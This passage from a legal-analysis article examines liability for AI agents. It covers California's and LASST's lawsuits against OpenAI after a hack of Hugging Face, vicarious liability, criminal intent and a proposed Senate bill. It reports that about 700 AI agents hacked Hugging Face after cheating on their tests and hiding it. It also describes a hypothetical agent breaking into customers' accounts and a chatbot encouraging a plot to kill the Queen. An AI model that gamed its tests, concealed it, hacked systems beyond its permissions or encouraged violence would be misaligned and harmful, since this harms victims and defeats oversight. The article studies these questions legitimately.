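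California bases its case on two laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances, which are activities that endanger the community. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total depends on what counts as a violation. If a judge counted one for each of the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack, each defendant would owe $1.75 million, which would hardly affect how much OpenAI spent on precautions. An order to change its practices could cost the company far more.

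OpenAI replied publicly that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. It told reporters that it had worked to "understand and address misaligned model activity", and listed steps such as publishing technical reports and strengthening its safeguards. That phrase attributes the misconduct to the models, but OpenAI did not tell reporters that it was free of liability because the models had acted on their own. If every lab has the same problem, the attack may look more foreseeable.

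A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST claims that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It says OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, and it cites Assembly Bill 316 to block the defense that the agents did the hacking. It wants a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's computers, not damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

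LASST may have a harder task than California. The computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes such access. Assembly Bill 316 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, but barring that defense doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. The bill also concerns harm to the plaintiff, and the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

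### Paying for someone else's wrong

If a court accepted that an AI had acted on its own judgment, the AI's owner might still have to pay. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The employee is liable too, but victims usually sue the employer because it has more money.

In an English case of 1862, a London bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival company's bus and damaged it. His employer had given him printed instructions not to race or obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay because he was doing his job, however badly, and trying to win passengers for the company. The debt-collecting agent's case is very similar, because the agent broke into the customers' accounts to bring in money for the firm. The firm could therefore be held liable even if it had expressly told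 the agent to obey the law.

Vicarious liability has limits, though, and may not cover an AI with aims of its own. An auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 employees. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than his employer's business. The firm could make a similar argument if its AI agent had emptied the accounts to pay for its own servers.

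OpenAI's agents are a harder case. Liu reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told a Senate hearing that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it. He described the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of that effort. An employee who broke into another company's computers to cheat on an exam set by his employer would not obviously be doing his employer's business. A court might then have to ask whether the employer had supervised him properly, and California is raising that kind of question.

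Courts can't currently apply vicarious liability to AI agents in the ordinary way, because it requires a wrong by an employee, and the law doesn't recognise wrongs by software. Legislators could extend the rule without making AI systems legal persons, and Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Personhood might help victims if the law classed the agent as an employee, but it could leave them worse off if the agent counted as an independent contractor, since businesses don't usually have to pay for their contractors' wrongs. A firm that wanted to avoid liability would therefore prefer to hire an agent from another company and describe it as a contractor.

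### Crimes that nobody intended

Customers can recover their money without proving that anyone meant to steal from them, but a prosecutor usually has to prove that a particular defendant had a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. That would be easy if the clerk had told the agent to break into the accounts. Someone who uses an innocent person, such as a child, to commit a crime is as guilty as if she had committed it herself, and the same would be true if she used an AI. The clerk could still be convicted if the agent were responsible too, because in English law a person who intentionally encourages or assists a crime can face the same charge as the person who commits it.

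The clerk asked for something lawful, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* uses a similar case to show how criminal law can leave nobody to convict. The user didn't intend the crime, the developer couldn't predict it, and the AI isn't a legal person and has no mind that the law recognises. If the agent used an odd-jobs website to hire a courier to collect a stolen bank card, and the courier thought he was collecting an ordinary parcel, he would have no guilty mind either.

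In another case discussed there, Jaswant Singh Chail told his AI companion that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and said he could do it. He broke into royal grounds with a crossbow, and a judge later found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason. English courts have said that a husband who replied "oh goody" to a man offering to kill his wife could be guilty of encouraging murder. A human friend who had sent Chail the same messages would probably have been guilty too. Chail could be held responsible for his own crime, so the responsibility gap covers only the chatbot's encouragement.

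Allowing courts to recognise an AI's guilty mind could increase the firm's liability instead of protecting it. Since a Supreme Court decision of 1909, American federal courts have been able to convict a company of crimes that its employees commit in their work and partly for its benefit. If courts treated the agent as an employee with criminal intent, they might convict the firm of hacking even if no human there had intended it. This would be a harsh way to close the responsibility gap, because the firm would be guilty even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

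Most reformers would prefer to change the rules for humans. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes making it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards, and holding users and people hired by AI agents strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. It would also hold developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. Strict liability seems harsh for the courier, who may have no special knowledge of AI. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the Senate hearing, would reserve strict liability for agents that cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Liu reports that Ohm thinks existing civil laws on negligence, defective products and deceptive practices may make companies liable in other cases, but expects the case law to be confusing.

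Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a law that bases liability on fault. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent was able to hack. Murphy said that executives could go to prison. The bill's prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's call for regulation as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

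Developers of leading models can hardly deny knowing that their models are able to hack, so most cases under the bill would depend on whether their precautions were reasonable. If the debt-collecting agent's developer had tested it properly and restricted what it could do, the developer would be innocent. The firm would be innocent too, as long as it had no idea the agent might hack anyone. The customers might still get their money back through a civil claim, but a prosecutor would have nobody to charge with the break-in. Whether that is a defect in the law depends on whether anyone deserved to be punished. If only the agent did, new offences for human beings wouldn't apply to it.
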